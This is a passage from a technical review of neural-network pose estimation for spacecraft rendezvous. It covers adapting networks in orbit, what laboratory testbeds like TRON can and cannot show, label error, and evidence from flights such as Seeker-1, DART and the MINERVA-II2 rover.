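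Park and D'Amico take three more precautions against wrong labels and overfitting. They train the network on the ground with heavy randomisation, so that its first estimates are good enough to guide the filter. They start training in orbit only after the filter has converged. They also leave time between training steps for the view to change, because repeated training on nearly identical images would overfit the network to a single view. They suggest a safe orbit around the target to see it from many sides.

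The method could improve both the network and the filter's steady-state error on testbed images of two simulated approaches, even when the network had too little training beforehand. The network's improvement across the whole set of testbed images depended on varied views. The harder approach gives the network less variety to learn from because it keeps a constant distance from a target that turns about one axis.

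A simple calculation shows which mistakes such a filter can remove. Suppose it corrects its prediction by a fixed share K of the difference from each new measurement, and the network's error is a constant b plus random noise with a typical size of σ. The filter's error then follows

eₜ = (1 − K)·eₜ₋₁ + K·(b + noise)

and settles around b, with a random part of size σ·√(K/(2 − K)). With K = 0.2, the filter removes two thirds of the noise but none of b. The label contains the same constant error as the network's output, so training can't correct it. A wrong focal length or a bent antenna could cause an error of this kind. If the error changes with the view, it averages out as the spacecraft moves, which is another reason to want varied views.

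If the filter has settled on a wrong orientation, its rejection rule may also discard correct keypoints because they disagree with that orientation, and the filter may then train the network to make the same mistake. The filter therefore has to converge on the correct orientation before it is used to train the network, and its own confidence isn't enough to prove that it has.

Research on small drones supports the general idea of learning from known motion. In *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Visual 3D Pose Estimation of Nano-drone Racing Gates*, Carlotti, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026) penalised a network when its estimates from two images disagreed with the drone's own measurement of how far it had moved between them. Position errors fell by 40 per cent and orientation errors by 37 per cent compared with a baseline. The gates stood still, but a spacecraft must also estimate how its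 target is turning, partly from the network's output.

### What still counts as a test

Most adapted networks on SPEED+ were trained on the same photographs used to score them, as the competition allowed. Their scores measure how well they do on images they have already seen, but a mission depends on how well they do on new ones. Janga and colleagues usefully specify that their keypoint system used the real recordings but no labels from them.

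Hadfield and colleagues' results suggest how much this can matter. Their network's pose error on lightbox was 0.047, so its mean rotation error there cannot have been much above 2.7 degrees. They then tested the same network, without further training, on two image sequences from SHIRT, which also show the mockup under lightbox lighting. The mean rotation error was 2.4 degrees on one sequence but 7.2 degrees on the other, which the lightbox score did not predict. The harder sequence shows a limited range of views, so reuse of the test images may not be the main reason for the larger error.

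A sound test of adaptation needs at least three separate groups of real images: one to adapt on, one to choose the settings with, and one to test on. Randomly dividing the images from a single approach isn't enough, because neighbouring images are almost identical. ECLIPSE, a labelled testbed collection (Chenni, Rathinam and colleagues, 2026), contains 14 approaches, each repeated under four kinds of lighting. A developer could adapt a network on some approaches under three kinds of lighting and test it on other approaches under the fourth. Dolgov is stricter and lets no real image influence training, tuning or the choice of model, which gives a clean baseline for measuring what adaptation adds.

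Training in orbit raises a harder problem, because after the first training step the spacecraft no longer uses the network that engineers tested on the ground. Park and D'Amico's method can change every weight in the network, and the final weights depend on which images the spacecraft took, in what order, and how wrong the filter was at the time.

Developers could limit the changes by freezing most of the network. Some methods adjust only the normalisation layers, which helped a little in Dolgov's experiments. But a change to one layer affects everything after it, so a mostly frozen network still needs testing. Park and D'Amico note that one common version of this approach needs batches of images to work properly, which takes computing time in orbit. Their own network has no batch normalisation to adjust.

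A spacecraft could easily keep a copy of the original weights to roll back to, since their network has 5.8 million parameters, or about 23 MB at 32 bits each. Deciding when to roll back is harder. An acceptance check on stored, labelled images would show whether the network had forgotten what it learned on the ground, but not whether it had improved on the images the spacecraft was now taking. Comparing the network's estimates with the filter's would be circular, because the filter supplied the labels used for adaptation. A separate distance sensor could expose a wrong range, though it might miss a flip. None of the spacecraft experiments described here tested such a check or a rollback, so their value in orbit is only inferred from their design.

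Engineers can also test the training procedure by running it on many recorded approaches, each time from the same starting weights, and looking at the worst resulting network. Each approach then counts as one trial, so Park and D'Amico's two approaches provide only two trials, even though they contain 4,742 testbed images.

A mission with time to wait could avoid much of the problem. The spacecraft would photograph the target from a safe orbit and send the images to the ground. Engineers would adapt the network on some of them and label others by hand for testing, as Wang and colleagues did with 150 photographs. The spacecraft would then approach with fixed weights that the engineers had tested on images of its actual target. Hadfield and colleagues' procedure already includes reviewing the generated labels, and this would be easier on the ground than during an approach.

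## What does a hardware-in-the-loop test show, and what does it miss?

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real components such as a camera, a mockup or a flight processor replace their simulated versions. The SPEED+ photographs come from one laboratory for such tests, Stanford University's Testbed for Rendezvous and Optical Navigation (TRON). Much of the evidence on the sim-to-real gap in rendezvous therefore depends on how well TRON reproduces conditions in orbit.

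### One photograph at TRON

The room is 8 m long, 3 m wide and 3 m high. A robot arm on the floor holds a half-size mockup of Tango. Another arm, which slides along a rail on the ceiling, holds the camera. Park and colleagues produced each SPEED+ photograph in six steps:

1. The software draws a random pose, for example with the satellite 8 m away and an antenna pointing towards the camera. Because the mockup is half-size, the camera has to be 4 m from it for the satellite to fill the same part of the image.
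2. The software converts this pose into commands for the arms. The mockup turns on the spot, while the camera moves but always looks along the length of the room.
3. For a lightbox image, one or two of ten calibrated light boxes provide the Earthshine, at a brightness that varies as it would with altitude. For a sunlamp image, an arc lamp with a curved mirror produces a parallel beam about as strong as sunlight in orbit. Black cloth covers the lights that are off.
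4. The camera takes the picture.
5. Twelve infrared cameras track markers on the mockup and the camera, and the arms report their own positions. The software combines both measurements to calculate the true pose, which becomes the label.
6. The software removes the arm and the rest of the room from the picture.

The team planned 1,000 photographs for each of ten lighting arrangements, seven with light boxes and three with the lamp.

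### The label limits what a test can measure

The arms can return to the same position within 0.03 mm, but the labels are less accurate. An arm measures the position of its own tip, but the label also depends on where the camera's optics and the mockup's axes are relative to the arms' tips. Engineers estimate these offsets by photographing a patterned calibration board from many positions.

In *Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying*, Ahmed, Bates and colleagues (2025) recalibrated TRON over a larger part of the room than earlier work covered. The mean errors were 4.0 mm and 0.37 degrees with the arms' measurements alone, and 6.7 mm and 0.36 degrees with the tracking cameras alone. Combining the two reduced the errors to 2.9 mm and 0.35 degrees. On the full-size satellite, 2.9 mm corresponds to 5.8 mm.

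If a network's estimate is wrong by an angle e and the label by an angle ℓ, the measured error can be anything from |e − ℓ| to e + ℓ. When the two errors have unrelated directions, it is typically about

√(e² + ℓ²)

With a label error of 0.35 degrees, a network that is off by 10 degrees gets a measured error of 10.01 degrees, and one that is off by 1 degree gets 1.06. But a network that is off by 0.1 degrees gets 0.36, almost the same as the 0.35 a perfect network would get. Label error was therefore irrelevant to the failures of 2021, but it starts to matter near the 1.17 degrees that Church and Nikolian reached.

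An error that repeats in every image is worse, because taking more images doesn't average it out. Suppose the calibration gets the camera's viewing direction wrong by 0.1 degrees. The label then puts the target off to one side by

10 m × tan(0.1°) = 1.75 cm

at a distance of 10 m, and by half as much at 5 m. Church and Nikolian's median position errors were 2.5 and 3.4 cm, so a misalignment of this size could account for a noticeable part of them.

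Park and colleagues could see some of these errors when they replaced the backgrounds of the lightbox images. Their software computed the satellite's outline from the label, so a wrong label left a gap between the outline and the satellite. They discarded 260 of the 7,000 planned lightbox images, most of them for this reason.

In *High-Fidelity Training and Validation of Miniature Distributed Space Systems*, Park, Sharma and D'Amico report that labels for the earlier SPEED photographs, which the 2019 competition used, were accurate only to the level of degrees and centimetres. Tests on those photographs could reveal gross failures but couldn't confirm that a network was accurate to 1 degree.

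### What other laboratories make real

Robot-arm testbeds such as TRON reproduce the view of an approach, but their motors don't move the mockup the way thrusters would. Other laboratories float spacecraft models on a thin film of air over a flat table. These models can push off, drift and collide realistically, but they can only slide in two directions and turn about one axis. In an optical stimulator, a real camera records a small screen through lenses. This tests the camera's optics and noise, but the scene is still rendered.

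| Facility | What it makes real | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TRON, Stanford | Camera, two kinds of calibrated light, many labelled poses | Half-size mockup made of substitute materials |
| GRALS, ESA | Camera and an approach path | Small mockup, one fixed lamp |
| EPOS 2.0, German Aerospace Center (DLR) | Relative motion down to contact | Robot arms produce the motion |
| Zero-G Lab, University of Luxembourg | Camera and an actual CubeSat | Very short distances |
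| Naval Research Laboratory | A robot arm that grasps its target | Mockups in the grasping tests |

*Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous (MMEDR-Autonomous)* reports that EPOS 2.0 covers the last 25 m of an approach. SPEED+, by contrast, contains no views from closer than about 2 m and no contact.

Cassinis and colleagues earlier recreated an approach to Envisat at ESA's GRALS. They report that the single fixed lamp simplified the lighting and that poor calibration of the mockup made the labels less accurate than TRON's. Park and colleagues give the mockup's scale as 1:25, so a 1 mm label error in the laboratory corresponds to 25 mm in orbit, compared with 2 mm for TRON's half-size mockup.

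The Luxembourg laboratory avoids imitation materials by using a real CubeSat, a small cube-shaped satellite. In *CubeSat-CDT*, Musallam, Rathinam and colleagues recorded 21 trajectories of it at distances of 0.65 to 1.2 m. They trained a network on images from the rendering program Blender, and its rotation error was 102 degrees on the laboratory images and 88 degrees on Blender images. The network had hardly learned the task even on Blender images, perhaps because the satellite looks similar from several sides, so the comparison reveals little about the sim-to-real gap.

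For two nights, engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory suspended spaceflight cameras and other sensors around a communications satellite in a Smithsonian museum hangar, because authentic satellite hardware was hard to find elsewhere, according to DVIDS. This tested how the sensors respond to real satellite surfaces, including the fine mesh of the reflectors, but not whether a robot could use the measurements to grasp anything.

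### Running a filter on recorded approaches

The image sequences in SHIRT, which also come from TRON, can show whether a navigation filter recovers from a run of bad estimates. Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Adaptive Neural Network-based Unscented Kalman Filter for Robust Pose Tracking*, simulated two scenarios for two orbits (3.3 hours) each. In the "hold", the spacecraft stays about 8 m from a target that turns at 1 degree per second about one axis. In the "approach", it slowly closes in on a target that tumbles about two axes. Each pose has a rendered image and a testbed image with matching light.

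One test used SPNv2, a network with one output for keypoints and another for pose. The filter receives both, so one output can make up for a failure of the other. The filter also adjusts how much weight it gives its model of the motion. Cassinis and colleagues ran a different network and filter on the same scenarios, but used one image every 30 seconds instead of one every 5 seconds, to simulate a slow onboard computer.

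| Test | Rotation error, rendered (degrees) | Rotation error, testbed (degrees) | Position error, rendered (cm) | Position error, testbed (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPNv2 alone, hold | 2.4 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 17.5 |
| SPNv2 alone, approach | 1.3 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| SPNv2 with filter, hold | – | below 2 | – | about 13.5 |
| SPNv2 with filter, approach | – | below 2 | – | about 5 |
| Cassinis and colleagues, with filter, hold | 0.7 | 14 | 13 | 25 |
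| Cassinis and colleagues, with filter, approach | 1.0 | 9 | 2 | 38 |

The results with a filter describe its behaviour after it has settled. Cassinis and colleagues' averages cover only the last 600 seconds of each scenario, or about 20 images. In Park and D'Amico's test, the filter removed most of the large rotation errors. In Cassinis and colleagues' test, a large gap remained even though rotation errors on rendered images were 1 degree or less. The tests differ in too many ways to identify one cause, but the longer interval between images in Cassinis and colleagues' test probably contributed. In the hold scenario, the target turns 5 degrees between images taken five seconds apart and 30 degrees between images taken 30 seconds apart.

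Their most useful finding is a failure that the rendered images had hidden. The filter judged the reliability of each keypoint by the spread of its heatmap. This worked on rendered images, but on testbed images the filter diverged immediately in both scenarios because it trusted keypoints that were badly wrong. Cassinis and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the uncertainty C from each heatmap by a factor c:

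R = c·C

The filter estimates c from the distance between recent keypoints and their predicted positions. If the heatmaps imply errors of 1 pixel but the keypoints are typically 5 pixels from their predicted positions, c rises to about 25, because R and C are squared errors. With this correction, the filter no longer diverged.

Park and D'Amico compared their errors with the docking requirements of Orbital Express, a US servicing mission. The sideways error was 1.6 cm or less against a limit of 5 cm, and the average angular errors were below 1 degree against a limit of 5 degrees. The distance error in the hold scenario was much closer to its limit, at 13.4 cm against 15 cm, though they describe the results as well within the requirements. That error varied by only 0.8 cm, so it was mostly a constant offset, which a filter can't average out. The comparison also assumes that errors measured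 at several metres would be similar during docking.

They then repeated the test 1,000 times with random errors in the spacecraft's knowledge of its own orbit and orientation. The filter converged every time at realistic noise levels, which is strong evidence that it can tolerate these errors. But every run used the same two image sequences, so the repetitions didn't test new lighting or a different approach path.

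### Letting the estimate steer

In a closed-loop test, a wrong estimate can change the next image. Ahmed and colleagues built such a test by connecting TRON to an orbit simulator. The simulator sends the current relative pose and lighting to the laboratory, the arms move, and the camera takes a picture. The network estimates the keypoints, the filter updates its estimate, and the control software decides whether to fire the thrusters. The simulator then applies the manoeuvre and calculates the next pose.

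They ran the same short inspection of Tango twice, once with rendered images and once with TRON. The spacecraft started about 10 m from the target, moved in to about 7 m and then backed away to 8.5 m. The table gives the mean navigation errors for each run and the fuel use, expressed as the total change in speed that the manoeuvres produced.

| Measure | Rendered images | TRON |
|---|---|---|
| Position error (cm) | 4.6 | 12.5 |
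| Rotation error (degrees) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Manoeuvres | 11 | 13 |
| Total change in speed (mm/s) | 5.78 | 6.91 |

The position error nearly tripled, but the spacecraft still completed the inspection, using 20 per cent more fuel. Much of the extra fuel went into a cluster of manoeuvres before the end of the first hour, when the filter's estimate had drifted far enough to trigger a backup control method. A test on stored images could have revealed the larger position error, but not how the spacecraft responded to it.

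After about two hours, the network briefly located the keypoints poorly. Ahmed and colleagues traced this to low contrast in the photographs and to a patch of the laboratory that the editing software had failed to remove. The filter increased its uncertainty estimate, as it should. The low contrast may resemble conditions in orbit, but the patch was a fault of the test, so the testbed can also make a network look worse than it is.

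One run of each kind is too few to separate the effect of the hardware from ordinary variation. At the first checkpoint, the spacecraft was closer to its planned position in the TRON run (9 cm away) than in the rendered run (29 cm), but at the next it was closer in the rendered run. A companion test at long range, in which the target was only a dot, also gave mixed results. After 12 hours, the hardware run had a smaller navigation error than the software run (23 m compared with 51 m), but its spacecraft was farther from the planned position (74 m compared with 10 m). Repeating each run with slightly different starting conditions would show how much of these differences is due to chance.

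The Naval Research Laboratory's grasping tests in the early 2000s included physical contact. According to DVIDS, the robot succeeded in about two of every three attempts, then in all three attempts of a demonstration for the programme's sponsor. A system that succeeds two times in three has about a 30 per cent chance of three successes in a row, so the demonstration was weak evidence that the robot had improved. The tests predate current networks, but the same calculation applies to any short demonstration.

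### Running on a flight processor

The closed-loop tests at TRON used real images but not a real flight computer, and the simulated thrusters produced exactly the commanded change in speed. Ahmed and colleagues list adding a representative flight computer as future work. Their laboratory has already used boards equivalent to flight computers to run software in real time for satellite-navigation tests, but not yet for the vision tests.

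A hardware-in-the-loop test can change the design. DVIDS reports that flight processors were so much slower than laptop processors that the Naval Research Laboratory's engineers had to redesign their algorithms. Timing the network on its own, as Church and Nikolian did on a small graphics computer, would reveal a network that is far too slow, but not what happens when the network, filter and control software have to share a processor.

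Researchers often use a cheaper computer as a stand-in for a flight processor. *Autonomous Rendezvous with Non-cooperative Target Objects with Swarm Chasers and Observers* (2023) describes a test of a network on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, with a small accelerator attached. The researchers chose it because its limited computing power and low power consumption resemble those of a spacecraft computer. The network had not been trained on the laboratory's mockup, which made the test more demanding. But it only had to find solar panels and the satellite's body, and a depth camera measured the distance, so the test doesn't show that a full pose pipeline would run fast enough on a flight processor.

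### What the laboratory changes

TRON's mockup matches Tango's shape closely, but its solar cells are printed on the kind of vinyl used on cars. Real cells usually have a glass cover that can reflect the Sun like a mirror. Imitation matt black thermal blanket covers the body, so the tests show little about satellites wrapped in shiny foil. The smaller scale also changes the texture, because a 1 cm wide wrinkle on the mockup corresponds to a 2 cm wide one on the satellite.

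Park and colleagues changed the lightbox photographs further by editing them. They kept only what was inside the mockup's computed outline, placed stars or a satellite photograph of the Earth behind it, then added blur and noise. The cropping removes any glow that extends beyond the mockup's edge, and part of the noise comes from software instead of the camera. The added Earth also casts no light on the mockup, and its sunlit side only roughly matches the direction of the light boxes.

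They couldn't cut out the satellite in the same way under the lamp, because the glare often spilled over its edges. A clean outline would have removed a real difficulty and revealed the satellite's shape. They instead blurred the unwanted objects and left an area of glare around the satellite, sometimes with an unnatural outline. They had good reason to edit the images, since competitors could otherwise have used the visible arm or lamps as clues to the pose. A mission team testing its own network has less need for such edits and could also report results on the unedited photographs.

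The most serious change is the removal of difficult sunlamp images. Park and colleagues don't say how many of the 209 discarded images had too much glare for a person to judge the pose and how many were editing failures.

Even a few of the discarded images could change the conclusion about rare failures. Church and Nikolian's best configuration flipped the target in 0.21 per cent of the remaining sunlamp images, or about six of 2,791. If it had also flipped the target in 21 of the 209 discarded images, the rate over all 3,000 would have been 0.9 per cent, more than four times as high. The number is unknown because nobody has published results on the discarded images. A network might also correctly estimate some poses that a person can't. Images with no usable information would still help test whether the system detects when it can't estimate the pose reliably.

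### Checking the testbed against flight images

Testbed images can be unrealistic even when good calibration makes their labels accurate. To check realism, Park and colleagues trained KRN five times on rendered images and tested it on SPEED+ testbed photographs and on 25 flight images of Tango from the PRISMA mission. For each set, they plotted the share of images with an error below each value. The curve for the flight images roughly overlapped those for the testbed images. They concluded that the two sources differ from rendered images by a similar amount and that testbed images are a viable substitute for flight images in such tests.

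Cassinis and colleagues made the same comparison with a more accurate network. The curve for the flight images lay mostly between the lightbox and sunlamp curves. They suggest the two kinds of laboratory light therefore represent realistic best and worst cases for orbit.

Twenty-five images can support only a weak version of either conclusion. If half of all possible flight images gave an error below some value, the share in a random sample of 25 could easily be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent. Two curves can therefore look alike even when the underlying error rates differ considerably. Training KRN five times reduces the effect of chance in training but adds no flight images. As Musallam and colleagues note, the 25 images also show little variety in pose, so they can't represent the worst lighting a spacecraft might meet.

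The overlap for KRN has another weakness, which more images alone wouldn't fix. With plain training, KRN failed on all three sets, and a network that fails on every set can produce similar curves even if it fails for different reasons. The augmentation results for KRN and for Park and D'Amico's SPNv3 are more informative. Stronger augmentation reduced both networks' rotation error on all three sets, but proportionally much more on the flight images. The testbed results correctly indicated that stronger augmentation would help in flight, but not by how much.

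*Training Datasets Generation for Machine Learning* (2024), which used an Envisat mockup and facilities at Airbus and DLR, including one also called TRON, concludes that images from selected laboratories are adequate for training networks. Whether such images are adequate for testing is a separate question. Images that lack the worst glare in orbit can still teach a network useful features, but a test without that glare would make the network seem more reliable than it is.

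A more direct check would recreate each flight image in the laboratory. Engineers would set the arms to the same pose, match the Sun's direction and compare the network's error on each pair of images. This would remove differences in viewpoint, which the overall curves mix with differences in light and materials. Errors in the flight images' labels would still limit the comparison, and 25 pairs would reveal only large mismatches. Ahmed and colleagues list further validation against data from space as future work.

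## What has happened when learned perception was used on images from space?

In September 2019, NASA's Seeker-1 used a neural network to find another spacecraft and navigate near it. Thruster failures ended the mission within minutes, but NASA's engineers judged that the vision system had worked. Most of the other evidence comes from researchers who ran pose networks on the ground, using photographs taken earlier in space.

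### Seeker-1 needed only a direction

Pedrotty, Sullivan and colleagues describe Seeker-1, a spacecraft the size of a loaf of bread, in *Seeker Free-Flying Inspector GNC System Overview*. NASA's Johnson Space Center had about 14 months and $1.8 million to build it. Seeker-1 rode into orbit on a Cygnus cargo craft. After Cygnus delivered its cargo to the International Space Station and left, Seeker-1 was to fly around Cygnus at a distance of about 30 m and take pictures.

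The vision system only had to give the direction to Cygnus, called a bearing. It did this in four steps:

1. A convolutional network found Cygnus in the image and drew a box around it.
2. Conventional image processing traced the outline of the craft inside the box.
3. The software calculated the centre (u, v) of the outlined area.
4. It converted the distance between that point and the image centre into two angles.

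For a simple camera, the horizontal angle is

arctan((u − u₀)/f)

where u₀ is the image centre and f the focal length in pixels, as in the pose equations. The vertical angle follows in the same way from v.

A bearing is much easier to estimate than a pose because it consists of two numbers instead of six and needs no keypoints. It is also less affected by errors that would ruin a pose estimate. If the outline misses part of the craft and its centre shifts by half a metre, the bearing from 30 m away is off by only about 1 degree. A network that confuses the front of Cygnus with the back can still estimate the bearing correctly. A laser rangefinder on Seeker-1 supplied the distance, so the camera and rangefinder together could locate Cygnus but not determine its orientation.

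Seeker-1's network had already flown with this easier task when Park and colleagues noted in 2021 that none had flown for pose estimation.

### How NASA chose the network

NASA started with three competing designs, according to Sullivan, Gambone and colleagues in *Rapid Development of the Seeker Free-Flying Inspector Guidance, Navigation, and Control System*. One used SIFT, a conventional method that matches small distinctive patches between images. Another used only a neural network. The third, which the University of Texas at Austin developed, was the combination of network and outlining. NASA stopped work on the network-only design in early 2018 because the agency lacked the resources, so it never reached the final comparison.

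The schedule left no time to photograph Cygnus with the chosen camera under orbit-like lighting, so in August 2018 NASA's engineers placed a similar camera in front of a high-resolution monitor, under a canopy with a black curtain to block room light. The monitor showed real and rendered images and videos, with and without Cygnus, against different backgrounds. The conventional algorithm almost always failed to separate Cygnus from the background, while the Texas system almost always found it and seldom reported Cygnus when it wasn't there.

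Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor in this test had less than twice the camera's resolution, and they call realistic ground testing of such systems "extraordinarily difficult". A monitor is also far dimmer than sunlit metal, so it can show a picture of glare but can't overload a camera the way real glare does.

Still, the test was good enough for NASA's decision. The engineers needed to choose between two candidates, not predict the error in flight. They had little idea what the flight images would look like, so they picked the candidate that performed better on varied images. Its lead was so large that a more realistic test would probably not have reversed the choice.

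UT Austin's *Maruthi Akella and Students Develop Intelligent Vision System for NASA’s Seeker-1* says the network was "pre-trained to recognize Cygnus" but doesn't say what images it was trained on. Seeker-1 is therefore evidence that a learned system can work on flight images, but not of how large the sim-to-real gap is.

### Two and a half minutes of flight

Seeker-1 left Cygnus on 16 September 2019. Pedrotty, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Seeker 1.0 GNC Flight Performance*, give the sequence of events:

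| Time after release | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 to 33 s | The rangefinder stops returning distances, and Seeker-1 points away from Cygnus |
| 68 s | An uncontrolled roll begins |
| 130 s | The ground loses contact |
| 150 s | Contact returns |
| 155 s | The ground loses contact again and sends a command to disable the craft |

The pointing error at 33 seconds probably came from a poor estimate of the gyroscope's constant error. Seeker-1 recovered from it using its other sensors, but could not recover from the roll. Four of its twelve thrusters had failed or were working only intermittently, so it could not push in one direction and had impaired control in several others. The mission did not meet even its minimum goal, which was to leave Cygnus, stop and take a picture from there.

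Perception didn't cause the loss. Pedrotty and colleagues report that the vision system "worked well", especially given that the camera's gain, which sets how strongly it amplifies light, was poor. This makes the result more interesting, because a rendered training set can easily leave out that kind of camera fault.

They did find a mistake in how the navigation software used the bearings. The software wrongly let the bearings change its estimate of how far Seeker-1 had travelled along its planned path. A navigation system can thus produce a wrong estimate even when the network's output is correct. The damage seems to have been limited here, since the onboard estimates were within 5 degrees and 5 m along each axis of the trajectory that engineers later reconstructed. But 5 m is a sixth of the planned 30 m, and a spacecraft about to grasp its target would need far more accurate estimates.

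The judgment that the vision system "worked well" also rests on a short flight. The system could produce two bearings a second, according to the Texas Spacecraft Laboratory's *Seeker*, so it could have produced about 310 in the 155 seconds before the final loss of contact. All were of the same craft in much the same light, so they are far less informative than 310 separate trials.

The flight produced more than 200 real images by UT Austin's count, and more than 100 by the Texas Spacecraft Laboratory's. The images had no time stamps, which makes them harder to use as a test set, because labeling an image from the reconstructed trajectory requires knowing when the camera took it. For a second flight, NASA planned to add time stamps, use a better camera, drop the conventional outlining step, and keep the network.

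### DART and the receiver that was perfect in simulation

A mismatch between a simulated sensor and a real one had already ruined a NASA rendezvous in 2005, though the spacecraft, DART, used no learned perception. DART was meant to approach a small communications satellite, MUBLCOM, without human control. NASA's investigation found that DART's satellite-navigation receiver measured velocity with an error of about 0.6 m/s, while the simulated receiver in the preflight tests had measured it perfectly.

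A velocity error of 0.6 m/s adds up to a position error of 36 m in a minute. DART's estimated position repeatedly disagreed with the measured one, and each time the software reset the estimate, it drifted off again. The spacecraft fired its thrusters to correct position errors that weren't real, used up its fuel far too early and collided with the satellite.

Better images would not have prevented DART's failure. Its tests could not reveal the fault because they simulated a perfect receiver. Any simulated component can have unrealistically little error, and a constant error in a familiar instrument may do as much harm as a flipped pose estimate.

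### A pose network on 540 photographs of Cygnus

Before Seeker-1 flew, its engineers hoped to upgrade the vision system to estimate a full pose instead of just a bearing. Pedrotty and colleagues thought a relatively small change to the network might be enough, and NASA funded the Texas laboratory to work on the upgrade. *Real-Time, Flight-Ready, Non-Cooperative Spacecraft Pose Estimation Using Monocular Imagery* describes the resulting network, which used the usual keypoint pipeline. It is one of the few pose networks tested on hundreds of photographs from orbit.

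The team rendered 20,000 images with ray tracing and kept a fifth for testing. Many had added glare, lens flare or blur, and in some the craft was partly out of frame. Some backgrounds were real photographs of the Earth, and others were random and deliberately unrealistic. The real test set was 540 photographs from NASA's image library. They didn't come from Seeker-1, and the cameras' fields of view ranged from 1.8 to 86.9 degrees.

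People labelled the photographs by laying a 3D model of Cygnus over each one and moving it until it fitted. To test the accuracy of this method, the team had people use it to label 540 rendered images with known poses. The median error was 1.7 degrees in orientation and 1.1 per cent of the distance in position. The error on the photographs may be larger, because the team's 3D model was imperfect and wouldn't have fitted the real craft as neatly as it fitted a rendered one.

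| Measure | Rendered images | Photographs from orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Median rotation error (degrees) | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| Mean rotation error (degrees) | 26.0 | 35.3 |
| Median position error (share of distance) | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Estimates rejected by an error check | 18% | 16% |
| Mean rotation error after rejection (degrees) | 6.5 | 29.9 |

The median errors roughly doubled, which is a mild loss of accuracy compared with the first SPEED+ tests. Labelling errors can account for only a small part of it. The comparison is less clean than the one in SPEED+ because the photographs also differ from the rendered images in viewpoint, distance and camera, although the craft was about the same size in both, at 231 and 232 pixels on average. The photographs are probably also a selective sample, since people tend to keep and publish pictures in which the subject is easy to see, while a navigation system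 has to work with whatever images its camera takes.

Before rejection, the mean errors on the rendered images and the photographs were fairly similar, but only because the rendered set contained many deliberately difficult images. The error check, a separate network that estimates how far off the keypoints are, removed most of the bad estimates from the rendered images but barely reduced the mean rotation error on the photographs.

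Most of the remaining errors were flips. Cygnus looks almost the same after half a turn around its barrel-shaped body, and two logos are the main difference between the two orientations. The team blames the imperfect 3D model for the network's failure to pick up such small features. When they counted both orientations as correct, the mean error after rejection fell from 29.9 to 8.4 degrees. Counting a flip as correct can lower the error on one image by at most 180 degrees, so at least 12 per cent of the accepted estimates, or about 54 photographs, must have been the wrong way round.

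A spacecraft can tolerate a half-turn error around the barrel if it only has to keep clear of Cygnus, but not if it has to reach a particular fitting on Cygnus's side.

The paper also claims that, apart from the symmetry problem, the network's combined pose error was lower on the photographs than on the much easier laboratory images from the 2019 competition. This holds only after the error check has removed the worst 16 per cent. Across all 540 photographs, the error was 0.53 even when flips counted as correct. It was 0.29 on the laboratory images, where the competition's rules allowed no rejection.

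Computing speed was less of a problem. The team ran the whole pipeline on the same type of small computer that Seeker-1 carried. It processed about one image every two seconds with standard software, and 6.6 images per second at 3.7 W after conversion to a format made for the processor, with no loss of accuracy. The pipeline had no navigation filter yet, and the team notes that testing one properly would require labelled image sequences from real approaches, which are even harder to get than single photographs.

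### Twelve pictures of a tumbling rover

Hayabusa2, a Japanese probe that visited the asteroid Ryugu, released a small rover called MINERVA-II2 in October 2019. The rover had already broken down, so the mission team used it as an object to track. It tumbled freely and provided no tracking aid, so to a camera it was much like a piece of debris. Price and Yoshida (2021), in *A Monocular Pose Estimation Case Study*, later tried to work out the rover's motion from pictures the probe took three seconds apart.

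The researchers trained a keypoint network on 10,000 rendered images. Because the real images were noisy, they focused on imitating the camera's faults. In each rendered image, their software cut out the dark tones, blurred the picture, let bright areas spill into neighbouring pixels, and added vertical streaks, stray particles and bright polygons like those in the flight images.

Price and Yoshida copied these faults from the same pictures they then used to test the network, and they also estimated the Sun's direction from those pictures. The study is therefore closer to domain adaptation by hand than to a blind test of simulation. A mission team would have to predict such faults before launch.

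The rover's shape caused more trouble than the noise. It is an eight-sided prism whose faces are nearly identical, so the network couldn't tell one corner from another. Price and Yoshida had it mark all visible corners without naming them, and they started the matching to the 3D model by hand. Even then, every image fit 16 orientations. In a separate trial, they rendered a fictitious rover with some solar panels removed so that every face was different. The pipeline could then track the rover's tumbling. That trial used only rendered images, but it suggests that symmetry caused much of the difficulty.

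Nobody knew the rover's true orientation, so only its speed could be checked. The Japanese space agency had calculated a release speed of 0.1924 m/s from the rover's later orbits. The network's estimate, based on 10 to 12 images, was 0.1934 m/s, or 0.5 per cent higher. A simple geometric method that used no network gave 0.1908 m/s by comparing the rover's apparent size with its true size in 19 images.

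The agreement is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the pose estimates are accurate. Speed depends on how the position changes, so a constant error in position would cancel out. Errors in direction also have little effect on the speed, because nearly all of the motion was straight away from the camera. The two methods give 30.5 and 19.7 mm/s for one of the much smaller sideways components, and their directions of travel differ by about 3 degrees, yet their speeds differ by little more than 1 per cent. The method without a network also did almost as well, so the speed check hardly tests what the network added.

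To test the effect of training length, Price and Yoshida trained versions of the network for between 1 and 50 passes through the rendered images. On one flight image, the version trained for one pass marked 11 corners, 2 of them seemingly wrong, while the version trained for 50 passes marked 5, all apparently right. They suspect that the network first learned to use strong contrast and the rover's broad shape, then came to rely on small local details that the real images lacked. Accuracy on rendered images would not have revealed this problem, and without labelled flight images, they had no reliable way to decide when to stop training.

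### Why networks that watch the Earth have an easier time

Ryall, of Defence R&D Canada, compared a detection network with a conventional image processor on more than 30,000 labelled images from space-based sensors. The task was to find satellites in the images, which doesn't require estimating their orientation.

Earth-observation satellites have another advantage: they can collect real images for as long as they work. ΦSat-1, an ESA experiment launched in 2020, used a neural network to detect cloudy images so that the satellite didn't have to send them to the ground. Its camera had not flown before, so the developers trained the network on adapted images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. These were real images of the Earth from orbit, so they differed less from what the new camera would capture than rendered images of spacecraft differ from real ones.

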